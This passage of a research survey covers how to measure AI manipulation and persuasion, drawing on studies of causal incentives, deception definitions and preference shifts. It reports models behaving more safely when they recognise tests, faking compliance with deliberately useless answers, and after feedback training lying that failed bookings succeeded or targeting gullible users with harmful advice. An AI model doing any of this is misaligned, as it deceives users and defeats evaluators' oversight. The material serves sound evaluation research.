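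Across the fifteen models, too, the more often a model declined, the lower its score (a correlation of −0.81), but the models that declined most tended to persuade best when they did try. Counting only the supporting paragraphs made the False Claim ranking follow capability and raised its average correlation with the other tests from −0.26 to 0.38. A low score on a manipulative task may therefore come from a skilled manipulator with good safeguards, which is reassuring only as long as the safeguards hold.

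Counting only the attempts a model makes can also mislead, because models differ in which claims they will argue for. Suppose two equally persuasive models each succeed with 90 per cent of plausible falsehoods and 50 per cent of far-fetched ones. If one argues for an even mix of the two kinds and the other only for the plausible ones, the first succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent, so the second looks more persuasive. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing the models only on claims that both argued for. Developers can also test a model before its final safety training, when it refuses less often. OpenAI runs MakeMePay and MakeMeSay both before and after adding safeguards.

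In *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), Kowal, Timm and colleagues measured willingness on its own. They wrote 600 statements, ranging from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and calls for violence, and told each model to persuade a simulated listener who started out disbelieving the statement. Another model then judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade, a refusal, or neither. Counting only refusals would miss replies like GPT-5.6 Sol's corrections, which do neither. Many models often attempted persuasion on harmful topics, including some where they would refuse a direct request for help, and jailbreaking (wording a request to get around a model's safeguards) made them more willing.

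This approach can cover topics too dangerous for a trial with people, but every model was told to persuade. The results therefore show how readily a model manipulates on request. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that a model that builds a user's trust for its own purposes is a different case.

Mistakes also need to be separated from lies. A statement is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. According to *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), the MASK benchmark measures how often a model lies when it has an incentive to contradict its own beliefs. Suppose two models each give 20 false answers out of 100. One believes all 20, while the other knows the truth in 15 of those cases. Both get the same score on a test of accuracy, but on a test of honesty the first has no lies and the second has 15. More knowledge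 would correct the first model's mistakes but do little to reduce the second model's lies.

### Willingness in one setting and another

A model's willingness to manipulate in one setting may be a poor predictor of its willingness in others. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models in simulated settings that included haggling, selling a defective product and arguing the false side of a debate. They varied how far the instructions allowed manipulation, how large the incentive was, and how hard it was to succeed honestly. When the instructions permitted manipulation, the models' rankings from five settings had an average correlation of only 0.055. The most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative in sales.

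Zaman and colleagues infer that models have no stable tendency to manipulate, but their evidence isn't quite strong enough to show this. With six models, a single rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.45 when the true value is zero. The settings also measured different things. The sales score measured propensity, as the share of answers that were misleading or false, while the debate score measured efficacy, since it depended on whether jurors' beliefs moved. These scores could disagree even if every model had a perfectly stable tendency to mislead.

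Their results on what drives manipulation are more useful for designing tests. Where a model could misstate facts, as in sales, the difficulty of succeeding honestly had the largest effect on manipulation. Where it could misrepresent its intentions or act against the user, instructions and incentives mattered more. Zaman and colleagues registered predictions based on this pattern before running a sixth setting, and the predictions held. In that setting, a model sorted a product manager's email under a hidden instruction to bury messages on certain topics, such as billing complaints. An evaluator who changes only the instructions will therefore probably learn a lot about manipulation in the email setting but much less about manipulation in sales.

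### When a model recognises the test

Willingness may also depend on whether the model thinks it is being tested. Let k be the share of conversations in which it recognises a test, $w_r$ its willingness in those conversations and $w_u$ its willingness in the rest. The evaluator then measures

$$w = k\,w_r + (1-k)\,w_u.$$

Suppose a model attempts manipulation in 60 per cent of conversations when it does not suspect a test and in 10 per cent when it recognises one. If it recognises 40 per cent of tests, its measured willingness is 0.04 + 0.36, or 40 per cent. If a new version has the same two rates but recognises 80 per cent of tests, its measured willingness is 0.08 + 0.12, or 20 per cent. Measured willingness has halved, although the new version would try to manipulate users just as often as the old one when it does not suspect a test.

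Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, looked for this effect in models' refusals of harmful requests. They varied the clues that a model was being tested and used another model to check whether its written reasoning mentioned being evaluated. The smallest models almost never mentioned it, while larger ones sometimes did even without clues. When Mistral Large had a record of five ordinary conversations, it responded safely in 15 per cent of cases and recognised the test in 15 per cent. When it had a record of its five most recent test questions instead, it responded safely in 92 per cent of cases and recognised the test in 97 per cent.

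Recognition may not explain all of that jump. When Fan and colleagues kept the test records but added a false statement that no evaluation was taking place, recognition fell to 6 per cent, while safe responses fell only to 72 per cent. The records reflected the model's earlier behaviour in the test, so the model may have been staying consistent with its past refusals. For another model, QwQ-32B, the same false statement cut recognition from 60 to 21 per cent and safe responses from 58 to 20 per cent, which fits the recognition explanation much better.

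These experiments did not involve persuasion, and the models are now old. Still, if more capable models are also better at recognizing persuasion tests, that could explain why the most capable models declined most often in the False Claim results. Ordinary safety training would also produce this pattern. One way to tell the two explanations apart is to run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and see whether willingness changes.

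Measured willingness can also be too high. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* found that some models pretended to comply with harmful requests while giving deliberately useless answers. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes, but they were not reliably more likely to fake. A model might also argue badly on purpose in a persuasion test, which would make it seem less persuasive than it can be.

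### When to subtract capability

The main objection to adjusting for capability is that capability may be what makes a model manipulative. A model needs knowledge and reasoning to work out what a listener fears or which half-truth she will accept. Adjusting for capability could therefore remove part of what the evaluator is trying to measure.

Suppose that, across many models, each extra unit of capability goes with three more points of movement toward false claims. A new version of a model gains one unit of capability and moves people 8 points toward false claims, up from 5. The adjusted change is zero because the gain in capability predicts the whole rise, but the new version still moves people three points further toward false claims than the old one did.

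Whether to adjust therefore depends on the question. The adjustment is appropriate when an evaluator wants to know whether a test adds anything to existing capability tests, or whether a model is unusually persuasive for its ability. It is unsuitable for a decision about release, because users face the whole effect regardless of its source. Using the adjustment to find causes is also risky, because models from different companies differ in age, size and safety training as well as capability, and a partial correlation can't hold all of these constant.

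A narrower adjustment is easier to defend. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write short messages about American policy issues and measured their effect on 25,982 people. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with about 2.9 more points of persuasion. The researchers also scored each message from 0 to 3 for basic task completion, with one point each for readable English, staying on topic and arguing the assigned side. After they adjusted for this score, size no longer significantly predicted persuasion.

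Staying on topic isn't a manipulative skill, so adjusting for task completion hides little that an evaluator would want to find. The adjustment suggests that many of the smaller models were unpersuasive because they wrote muddled messages. But model size and task completion rose together, and neither was randomly assigned, so Hackenburg and colleagues warn against relying heavily on this explanation. The adjustment also can't separate the best models in their sample, which had perfect scores for task completion.

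### Training the same model to persuade

An experiment can avoid most of these difficulties by changing how persuasive a model is without changing the model itself. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), as part of three trials in which 19 models discussed political issues with 76,977 people in the UK.

Model size still mattered in these conversations. Among models the researchers trained in the same way, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model was associated with 1.8 more points of persuasion. But two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, and the more persuasive version's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI may have changed many things between the two versions.

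The researchers then tried two kinds of persuasion training on the open models Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. In one, the model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier trial. In the other, the unchanged model wrote at least a dozen possible replies at each turn, and a reward model trained on over 56,000 conversations picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

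| Method | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Picking the most persuasive reply | +2.3 | −2.2 |

Picking replies is the clearest case so far of influence growing without a capability gain. The model that wrote the replies had the same knowledge as before, and people were randomly assigned to talk to different versions, so there was no need to subtract capability statistically. Imitation improved accuracy with no detectable change in persuasion. An evaluator who measured only accuracy or only persuasion would have misjudged both methods.

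Even so, the system as a whole was not quite the same, because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, which is much more capable than the smaller Llama. Some of the replies it rejected may simply have been confused. With its help, the smaller Llama's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching or beating the older version of GPT-4o. Picking replies added only 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained extensively. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' replies varied less, leaving less to choose from, but there were probably also fewer muddled replies to weed out. A control in which the same GPT-4o picked the clearest reply, or the most accurate one, would show how much of the gain came from selecting for persuasion.

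The loss of accuracy doesn't prove that false claims persuaded people, because picking replies also added about one checkable claim per conversation, and conditions with more claims tended to be more persuasive. The larger Llama was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to use made-up information than when they told it to use facts and evidence. But the instruction to use made-up information raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect.

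## Testing whether influence is a means or a by-product

Hackenburg's team deliberately rewarded persuasion by having a reward model pick the most persuasive of a dozen replies, which explains why the system became more persuasive. Most developers instead reward clicks, ratings or sales, and people change their minds in the process. The system may change their minds because this raises its score, or the change may be a by-product of doing the task.

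People sometimes worry that an AI influences us "toward its own ends". Without implying a mind, this can mean that a system's behaviour is organised around some result, so that the behaviour changes when it is no longer needed for that result. A thermostat fits this definition because it turns the boiler off if somebody warms the room with a fire. In the same sense, an assistant frightens people as a means to a sale if it stops frightening them once fear no longer affects whether it gets credit for the sale.

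### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* breaks manipulation down into four features, which need different kinds of evidence.

| Feature | What it means | Where evidence can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people raises the system's reward in training | The design of the training |
| Intent | The system acts as if it were planning how the influence serves a goal | How its behaviour changes when circumstances change |
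| Covertness | People don't know how the system is trying to change them | Asking them, or testing how well they understand the system |
| Harm | People end up worse off than they would have been otherwise | A comparison with what would have happened without the influence |

The incentive is the easiest to establish, because a developer can inspect the reward and the data before anyone uses the system, though outsiders usually can't. Covertness is harder to measure than it looks, because asking people whether a system tried to change them may prompt them to say yes, and even the system's designers may not understand everything it does. Measuring harm also requires judging which changes are bad. Nobody can observe intent directly, and researchers have not agreed on how to infer it.

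A model can use manipulative tactics without an incentive to manipulate, or have the incentive without the tactics, so an evaluator can't infer one from the other. A model may reproduce a con artist's methods because its training data contained them, even though training never rewarded them. Another model may have a strong incentive to manipulate but never learn how, because it had too little training or ability.

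### From action to opinion to reward

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses incentives with causal influence diagrams. The nodes in these diagrams represent the system's decision, its reward (or utility), and other relevant facts about the world. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second.

Suppose a system chooses posts for a news feed and gets a reward for every click. In a causal diagram of this system, one arrow runs from the posts to the clicks, because some posts are more interesting than others. Another runs from the posts to the reader's opinions, and a third from those opinions to the clicks. The system can therefore get clicks by choosing posts that already suit the reader, or by changing the reader's opinions so that the reader clicks more often.

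In the invented example below, angry readers click more on everything, while angry posts are slightly less interesting in themselves.

| Share of posts clicked | Readers stay calm | Readers become angry |
|---|---|---|
| Calm feed | 30% | 45% |
| Angry feed | 25% | 40% |

Readers shown a calm feed stay calm and click on 30 per cent of the posts, while readers shown an angry feed become angry and click on 40 per cent. The angry feed gets more clicks only because it makes readers angry. If they had seen the same angry posts and stayed calm, they would have clicked on only 25 per cent.

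Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. Let U be the reward, X the thing the system might influence, and $X_d$ the value X would have if the system had made decision d. The system has the incentive if, for some d and every optimal policy π* (a policy is a rule for choosing actions),

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U],$$

where both averages are conditional on what the system observes before deciding. The right-hand side is the reward the best policy actually earns, here 0.40. The left-hand side keeps that policy's posts but sets the readers' opinions to what a calm feed would have produced, which gives 0.25. The two differ, so changing opinions is worth something to the system.

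Everitt and colleagues also prove that this incentive is possible only if the diagram contains a path of arrows from the decision, through X, to the reward. If there is no such path, a developer can rule out the incentive without knowing any of the numbers. For example, if the posts make readers angry but their anger has no effect on the reward, no path leads from anger to the reward. The best policy may still anger every reader, but only as a side effect.

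The diagram is less useful for showing that a problem is serious. A path shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. Almost any assistant trained on users' ratings has a path from its reply, through the user's state of mind, to the rating. Someone also has to draw the diagram correctly, for example by deciding whether a reader's beliefs and preferences are one node or two.

### Intention and deception as patterns of behaviour

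A path in the diagram shows what a system could gain. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines what it means for the system to act for the sake of that gain. An agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it, were the outcome guaranteed under that action too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he could get the money anyway. Guaranteeing the car's destruction would not change his plan, so he did not intend to destroy it.

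In the news feed example, suppose a calm feed were guaranteed to make readers just as angry as the angry feed does. It would then earn 45 per cent, more than the angry feed's 40, so by this definition the system chose the angry feed in order to anger people. Now suppose the angry feed earned its 40 per cent because it had better photographs, regardless of readers' mood. Guaranteed anger would leave the calm feed at 30 per cent, so the anger would be a by-product. The full definition allows for several reasons acting together, but counts only the smallest set of outcomes that explains the choice, to exclude side effects.

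Because evaluators rarely know what a system is trying to maximise, Ward and colleagues add a version that relies on behaviour alone. The evaluator fixes the outcome and checks whether the system's behaviour changes. In one case they discuss, other researchers had trained an agent on a video game in which the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it still ran to the end. They had rewarded it for collecting coins, but it had learned to run to the right. An assistant trained on ratings may likewise have learned something that merely coincided with good ratings during training.

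The definition of deception builds on this. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates an account that Ward developed with other colleagues. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver does not believe it. Belief is also defined by behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false.

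They illustrate it with an army that is strong 90 per cent of the time. The army gets two points if it isn't attacked and one point for doing what suits it, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. Its opponent can't see its strength and attacks only if the army retreats. A weak army therefore gets two points for defending and one for retreating, though retreating would give it three if the opponent were certain not to attack. So the weak army defends in order to prevent an attack, and the opponent wrongly treats it as strong. The army doesn't count as believing that it is strong, because it would defend whether it observed that it was strong or weak. All three conditions hold, and none of them requires a claim about what the army is thinking.

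These definitions are harder to apply to language models. Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4 by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the outcome had already happened. When they told it to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a yellow fruit. As we would expect, it stopped hinting if the user had already said the word and kept hinting if the user said "apple". But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach him. More likely, the extra sentence named the explosive, which either alerted the model to what it was translating or made it weigh safety more heavily.

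This difficulty is general because the usual way to guarantee an outcome to a language model is to write a sentence, and the sentence may change more than the outcome. It is just as hard to determine what a model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily respond to a description of a situation by playing a role. Ward and colleagues also prove that their behavioural test agrees with the fuller definition only for a system that responds optimally to every change in its circumstances, and acknowledge that it's unclear how closely language models meet this condition.

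### Varying only the payoff

An evaluator can avoid much of this by changing what the model is rewarded for instead of asking what it believes. The evaluator keeps the task the same, varies only whether swaying the person raises the reward, and checks whether the model's tactics change accordingly.

Suppose an assistant advises people on phone plans. In a random half of its training conversations, it gets a higher reward if the customer picks the more expensive plan. In the other half, its reward depends only on whether its recommendation fits the customer's usage, according to an answer key, whatever the customer chooses. A line in its instructions tells it which rule applies. The customers, plans and facts are alike in both halves. Before and after training, judges who can't see that line count the conversations in which the assistant uses a manipulative tactic, such as inventing a deadline.

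| Conversations with a manipulative tactic | Influence pays | Influence does not pay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 4% | 1 point |
| After training | 18% | 6% | 12 points |
| Change | 13 points | 2 points | 11 points |

The bottom right-hand figure is a difference in differences:

$$(18 - 5) - (6 - 4) = 11.$$

The rise from 5 to 18 per cent would overstate the effect of the payoff, because tactics also became slightly more common in conversations where they earned nothing. The 12-point gap after training would also overstate it, because the gap was already one point before training, perhaps because mentioning sales made the assistant pushier. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one corrects for both problems and leaves 11 points. If tactics had risen to 18 per cent in both kinds of conversation, the effect would be about zero (minus one point), and the evaluator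 would look for another cause, such as a new style of writing.

With 500 conversations in each of the four groups, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 16 points. With only 100 in each, it runs from just above zero to about 22, so a small pilot could easily miss an effect of this size.

The calculation assumes that, without the reward, use of the tactics would have risen by the same two points in both kinds of conversation. This assumption fails if habits learned where influence is rewarded spread to conversations where it isn't. The reward might then have caused some or all of the two-point rise as well, and 11 points would be an underestimate. An evaluator can check by training another copy of the model without ever rewarding influence. If that copy's rates stay at 5 and 4 per cent, the reward accounts for all 13 points of the rise where influence is rewarded, and for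 the two points elsewhere.

Akbulut's team gave a model a hidden goal through its instructions, which tests how a finished model responds to being asked to persuade. The phone-plan experiment would instead change the payoff in training, to show what the reward had taught the model. It could still fail if the model recognises the test and behaves well in both conditions. The evaluator needs to count tactics as well as sales, because a reward for sales can also produce better honest explanations.

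### Systems that learned to change their users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran an early experiment of this general kind, but varied the learning method instead of the reward. They were interested in systems that predict what people will click, which can improve by predicting better or by making their users more predictable. They call the incentive to make users more predictable hidden when it is present but the system cannot learn to follow it.

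One test is a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. The agent's objective is to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should never cooperate. Cooperation represents giving up some reward now to change users so that they will be easier to predict later.

With ordinary training, agents almost never cooperated. They often did once population-based training was added, especially in large populations, even though the reward was the same. This method runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Agents that happened to cooperate were doing better by the time selection took place, so selection favoured cooperation in a way that ordinary training could not. A company does something similar when it releases several versions of a product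 and keeps the one with the best engagement figures. A diagram of the training run alone would not show this selection step.

Even without this outer selection, another common method, Q-learning, failed in three of five runs, with the agent cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The agent had picked up a correlation between cooperation and higher rewards, which arises because an agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago.

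Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose articles changed readers' interests and their loyalty to the service. Population-based training raised its accuracy sooner, but readers' interests drifted faster and further. Among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, those trained this way changed their readers more than equally accurate ones that weren't. Because the researchers built the simulation so that articles changed people, it can't show how often this happens in real life, but it does show that the learning method can determine how much a system exploits its ability to change them.

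One way to try to remove a system's incentive to influence people is to rotate learners between copies of the environment, so that each one leaves before it can benefit from the changes it has made. In experiments, this mostly worked in simple games but not in a recommender system. If influence drops after rotation, that is evidence that the system was benefiting from the people it had changed. If influence doesn't drop, it may be a by-product, or the rotation may have failed to remove the benefit.

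Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) came closer to the phone-plan experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or violence. Some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, and the rest did not. The model also received descriptions that portrayed the first group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the second as independent.

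The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the first group, even when that group made up only 2 per cent of users, and behaved appropriately with the second. The task and the model were the same for both groups, and the harmful replies appeared where they were rewarded. The model still targeted the first group when the researchers left out the statement that those users were gullible, so the targeting did not depend on that cue.

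Such targeting is easy to miss in an average. Suppose a model encourages harm in 90 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 1 per cent of conversations with everyone else. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, the overall rate is only about 2.8 per cent, but an evaluator who compared the two groups would see a gap of 89 percentage points. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and the scores often hardly changed. The model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored no differently from the original. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

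Users in the therapy result already wanted to do the harmful thing, so the model could earn its thumbs-up by agreeing with them, without changing their minds. Another setting better fits the path from action to person to reward. Its users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience in the short term and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic if it applies to everyone, but argue that a model could find the few people for whom it holds.

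In a ticket-booking setting, a model changed its tactics when the rewards changed. The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this and gave bad ratings when told about the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the lying stopped because it was no longer rewarded. The model instead tried to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather, because this subtler way of avoiding a bad rating was still rewarded.

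Language models played these users and produced the ratings, so the experiments show what training does if people give such feedback, not how many people would. Wen's team used human judges but studied wrong answers, not the encouragement of harm.

### Steering without a plan

Williams and colleagues asked a model trained in the therapy setting to reason privately before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, sometimes misreading the user's situation to do so, and it often expressed a willingness to deceive people for their supposed benefit. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and treat it cautiously, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it actually arrives at its reply. Reasoning that sounds benevolent is therefore poor evidence that influence is a by-product, and sinister reasoning doesn't prove that the model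 planned to influence the user.

More capable models have also steered people in simulations of office work. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) describes models that coached a human to disclose confidential information and models that mislabelled transcripts to shape what happened later. To try to distinguish such behaviour from ordinary mistakes, the researchers examined what the model seemed to know, what else it could have done, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how it behaved in similar scenarios.

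These cases show that a model can steer a colleague or an evaluation without a user asking it to. They don't show how common this is, because the researchers were searching for failures and tailored the scenarios to particular models. They ran each scenario 20 times per model, which they consider enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not enough to rank models. To establish that steering was a means, an evaluator would have to rerun the scenario with the outcome already settled, so that steering could achieve nothing, and see whether the model stopped steering.

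Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, give a reason to be careful about inferring strategy from success. They tested whether o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, could plan its arguments around what a listener knew and wanted. The persuader had to get a listener to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The listener initially preferred a different one and lacked four of the nine relevant facts. Learning two of those four would lead the listener to choose the persuader's proposal, but learning all four would lead them to choose the third, so the persuader had to select which facts to reveal.

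In the first experiment, the listener was a program that responded only to relevant facts. o3 did very well when it could see what the program knew and valued, but no better than chance when it had to find this out by asking. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions. The listeners in the next two experiments were people, who played an assigned role in one and expressed their own views in the other. o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders in these experiments, although the difference was statistically significant only when o3 could see the listener's knowledge and values.

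A model can persuade people without working out what is in their minds, perhaps because its rhetoric works on most of them. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that it is strategically steering each listener. But influence can still be a means in the sense that matters for training. If training rewards a phrase that frightens people into buying, the model may learn to use it with everyone, without planning around any particular person. The payoff experiment would detect this kind of influence, which a search for planning would miss.

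This result is only partly reassuring. It comes from one model, o3, which newer models have overtaken, and o3 failed when it had to ask questions, not when it had to use the answers. An assistant that stores a profile of its user already has some of the information that o3 failed to obtain.

### Cutting the path

If a system can increase its reward by changing a person's opinion, a developer can try to remove that incentive with path-specific objectives, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2022. These calculate the reward as though the system's action had not affected whatever the developer wants to protect in the person, such as their opinion. In the news-feed example, the developer would score both feeds as if readers had stayed calm. The calm feed then scores 30 per cent and the angry one 25, so the system has no incentive to make anyone angry.

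Everitt and colleagues describe a related redesign that rewards the system for the clicks a separate predictor forecasts, rather than for actual clicks. The predictor must forecast what readers would click as they were before the feed changed them. If the developer trains it on readers whom the feed has already angered, the predictor will again reward angry posts. One remedy is to predict the clicks each post would get if readers saw it on its own.

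Evaluators can also train one copy of a model with the ordinary reward and another with the path cut, then compare how often each uses manipulative tactics. In the phone-plan example, the developer could score the second copy on how well the plan matches needs the customer wrote down before the conversation. Suppose the ordinary copy uses manipulative tactics in 18 per cent of conversations and the second copy uses them in 7 per cent. Then 11 percentage points depended on the reward for changing people's choices, and the other 7 came from elsewhere, such as habits learned from imitating human salesmen. A model may still change people as a by-product, because cutting the path doesn't forbid influence.

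The comparison is fair only if cutting the path leaves the rest of the task intact, and often it won't. Sahbane and colleagues tried path-specific objectives in two small games. The method produced an honest agent in the army game. In the other, an agent could earn points only by telling a second agent which of three numbers to bet on, so removing its influence left it with nothing to learn. They also tested shielding, which checks every new policy for deception and rejects any that fails. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games, but it relied on checking every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games.

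A tutor, like the agent that gives betting tips, must change people's beliefs to succeed, so the developer has to choose which parts of a person to protect. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* calls these the "delicate state", which might include someone's moods or political opinions but not their knowledge of algebra. The method also needs an estimate of how each protected part would have changed without the system, since people change their opinions for many other reasons.

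## When the system changes what people want

Talking to an assistant doesn't change how a customer uses her phone, so the needs she wrote down beforehand remain a fair standard. But her tastes and priorities can change, and a system she uses every day may help change them. Her satisfaction can then rise because she has come to want what the system provides.

Suppose an AI assistant helps a woman plan her evenings. At first she spends half of them with friends, which she rates 8 out of 10, and half watching television series, which she rates 4. After a year of the assistant's suggestions, she watches series every evening, and her tastes have reversed.

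| Judged by | Half friends, half series | All series |
|---|---|---|
| Original preferences (friends 8, series 4) | 6 | 4 |
| Present preferences (friends 4, series 8) | 6 | 8 |

A satisfaction survey would record a rise from 6 to 8, but by her original preferences, her evenings have gone from 6 to 4. Neither figure is the true one by itself, because the 8 describes how she experiences her evenings now, with tastes the assistant may have shaped, and the 4 relies on tastes she no longer has.

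We also can't cleanly divide the two-point rise between better evenings and changed tastes, because the split depends on which change we count first. If we count the change in her evenings first, she loses two points, then gains four when her tastes change. If we count the change in her tastes first, she gains nothing from it, because both sets of preferences rate the old mix at 6, and the new evenings then add two points. We also can't tell from the numbers whether the change was good for her. They would be the same if she had joined a choir instead of watching series and discovered that she loves singing.

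### Estimating what people would otherwise have wanted

People's tastes also change without any assistant, so an evaluator needs a baseline of natural change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to estimate this baseline for recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos people see.

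Developers can estimate how a new recommender would shift people's preferences before they release it. One method represents a person's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, $u_t$, and the item she picks as another list, $x_t$. Multiplying the two together gives her engagement with the item. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so developers assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, and train a neural network to infer preferences from records of what people were offered and what they picked. To forecast the new recommender's effect, they let it offer items to simulated people, have the network predict each choice, add that choice to the history, and repeat.

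They then compare the forecast with preferences they consider relatively safe, $u_t^{\text{safe}}$. One candidate is the person's initial preferences. The other is natural change, which they approximate with the preferences she would develop if a recommender showed her items at random. The distance is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right],$$

which is how much more she values the chosen items than she would have with the safe preferences.

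In the evenings example, the distance from her original preferences is 8 − 4 = 4 points per evening. If her tastes would have drifted to 6 for both activities anyway, the distance from natural change is only 2. If she would instead have grown closer to her friends and rated series at 3, that distance is 5. The assistant and the evenings are the same in all three cases, so the distance depends on the baseline.

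To discourage such shifts, Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders to maximize the sum of three scores: engagement under the person's current preferences, under her initial preferences, and under the preferences she would have developed if shown random items. They tested this on simulated users who became easier to engage if they developed certain tastes.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural change |
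|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, with penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender with the highest engagement showed people items that had about zero value under their initial preferences. The penalty largely prevented this. It also reduced engagement by nearly 30 per cent, although the paper describes the reduction as slight. The recommender that optimized only for immediate engagement also shifted people's tastes, though less.

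These scores use the simulated users' true preferences, which a real company would never have. Estimates from the trained network still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but they badly underestimated the shift. For the long-term recommender without a penalty, the true distance from natural change was 7.49 + 1.09 = 8.58, while the network's estimates give 3.53.

The experiment also doesn't show how either baseline would perform alone, because the penalty gave them equal weight. The two can conflict. Using only initial preferences would reward a recommender for keeping people from changing, while the natural baseline depends on what content is available. If most of the available videos are angry, choosing among them at random isn't neutral. Like Krueger's simulation, this one can't show how often real recommenders shift people's tastes.

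With a chat assistant, an evaluator can use a control group to measure natural change. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day trial in which people had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with an AI. At the end, after adjustment for initial preference, the odds of preferring an AI for discussing personal matters were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group. Both groups had talked to an AI for a month, so familiarity alone can't explain the difference.

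In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice daily for five days, and some of the models adapted to them personally. Several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated use. Without a non-personalised group, a simple before-and-after comparison could easily have attributed those changes to personalisation.

### Which preferences should count

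Even with a perfect estimate of the shift, an evaluator must still decide whose judgment to use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight possible standards. In its model, a person's evaluation of each event depends on her current state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change that state.

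| Standard | Preferences that judge the outcome | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Those she has at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial | Those she had at the start | Prevents growth, or leads her somewhere she comes to hate |
| Natural change | Those she would have developed without the system | Gives up on improving her preferences, and can still permit bad influence |
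| Constrained real-time | Those she has at each moment, with influence forbidden | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | Those she has now, ignoring later effects | Permits quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still lead her away from it |
| Unanimous improvement | Every set she could come to have | May permit only inaction |

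Carroll and colleagues illustrate the real-time standard with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. Showing him the first one scores −100, and each later one scores +100, so from the third step the system has a positive total for converting him. The final standard is even more permissive, because only the converted Bob's opinion counts. They consider ordinary RLHF similar to the final standard, because raters judge an answer after it may have persuaded them.

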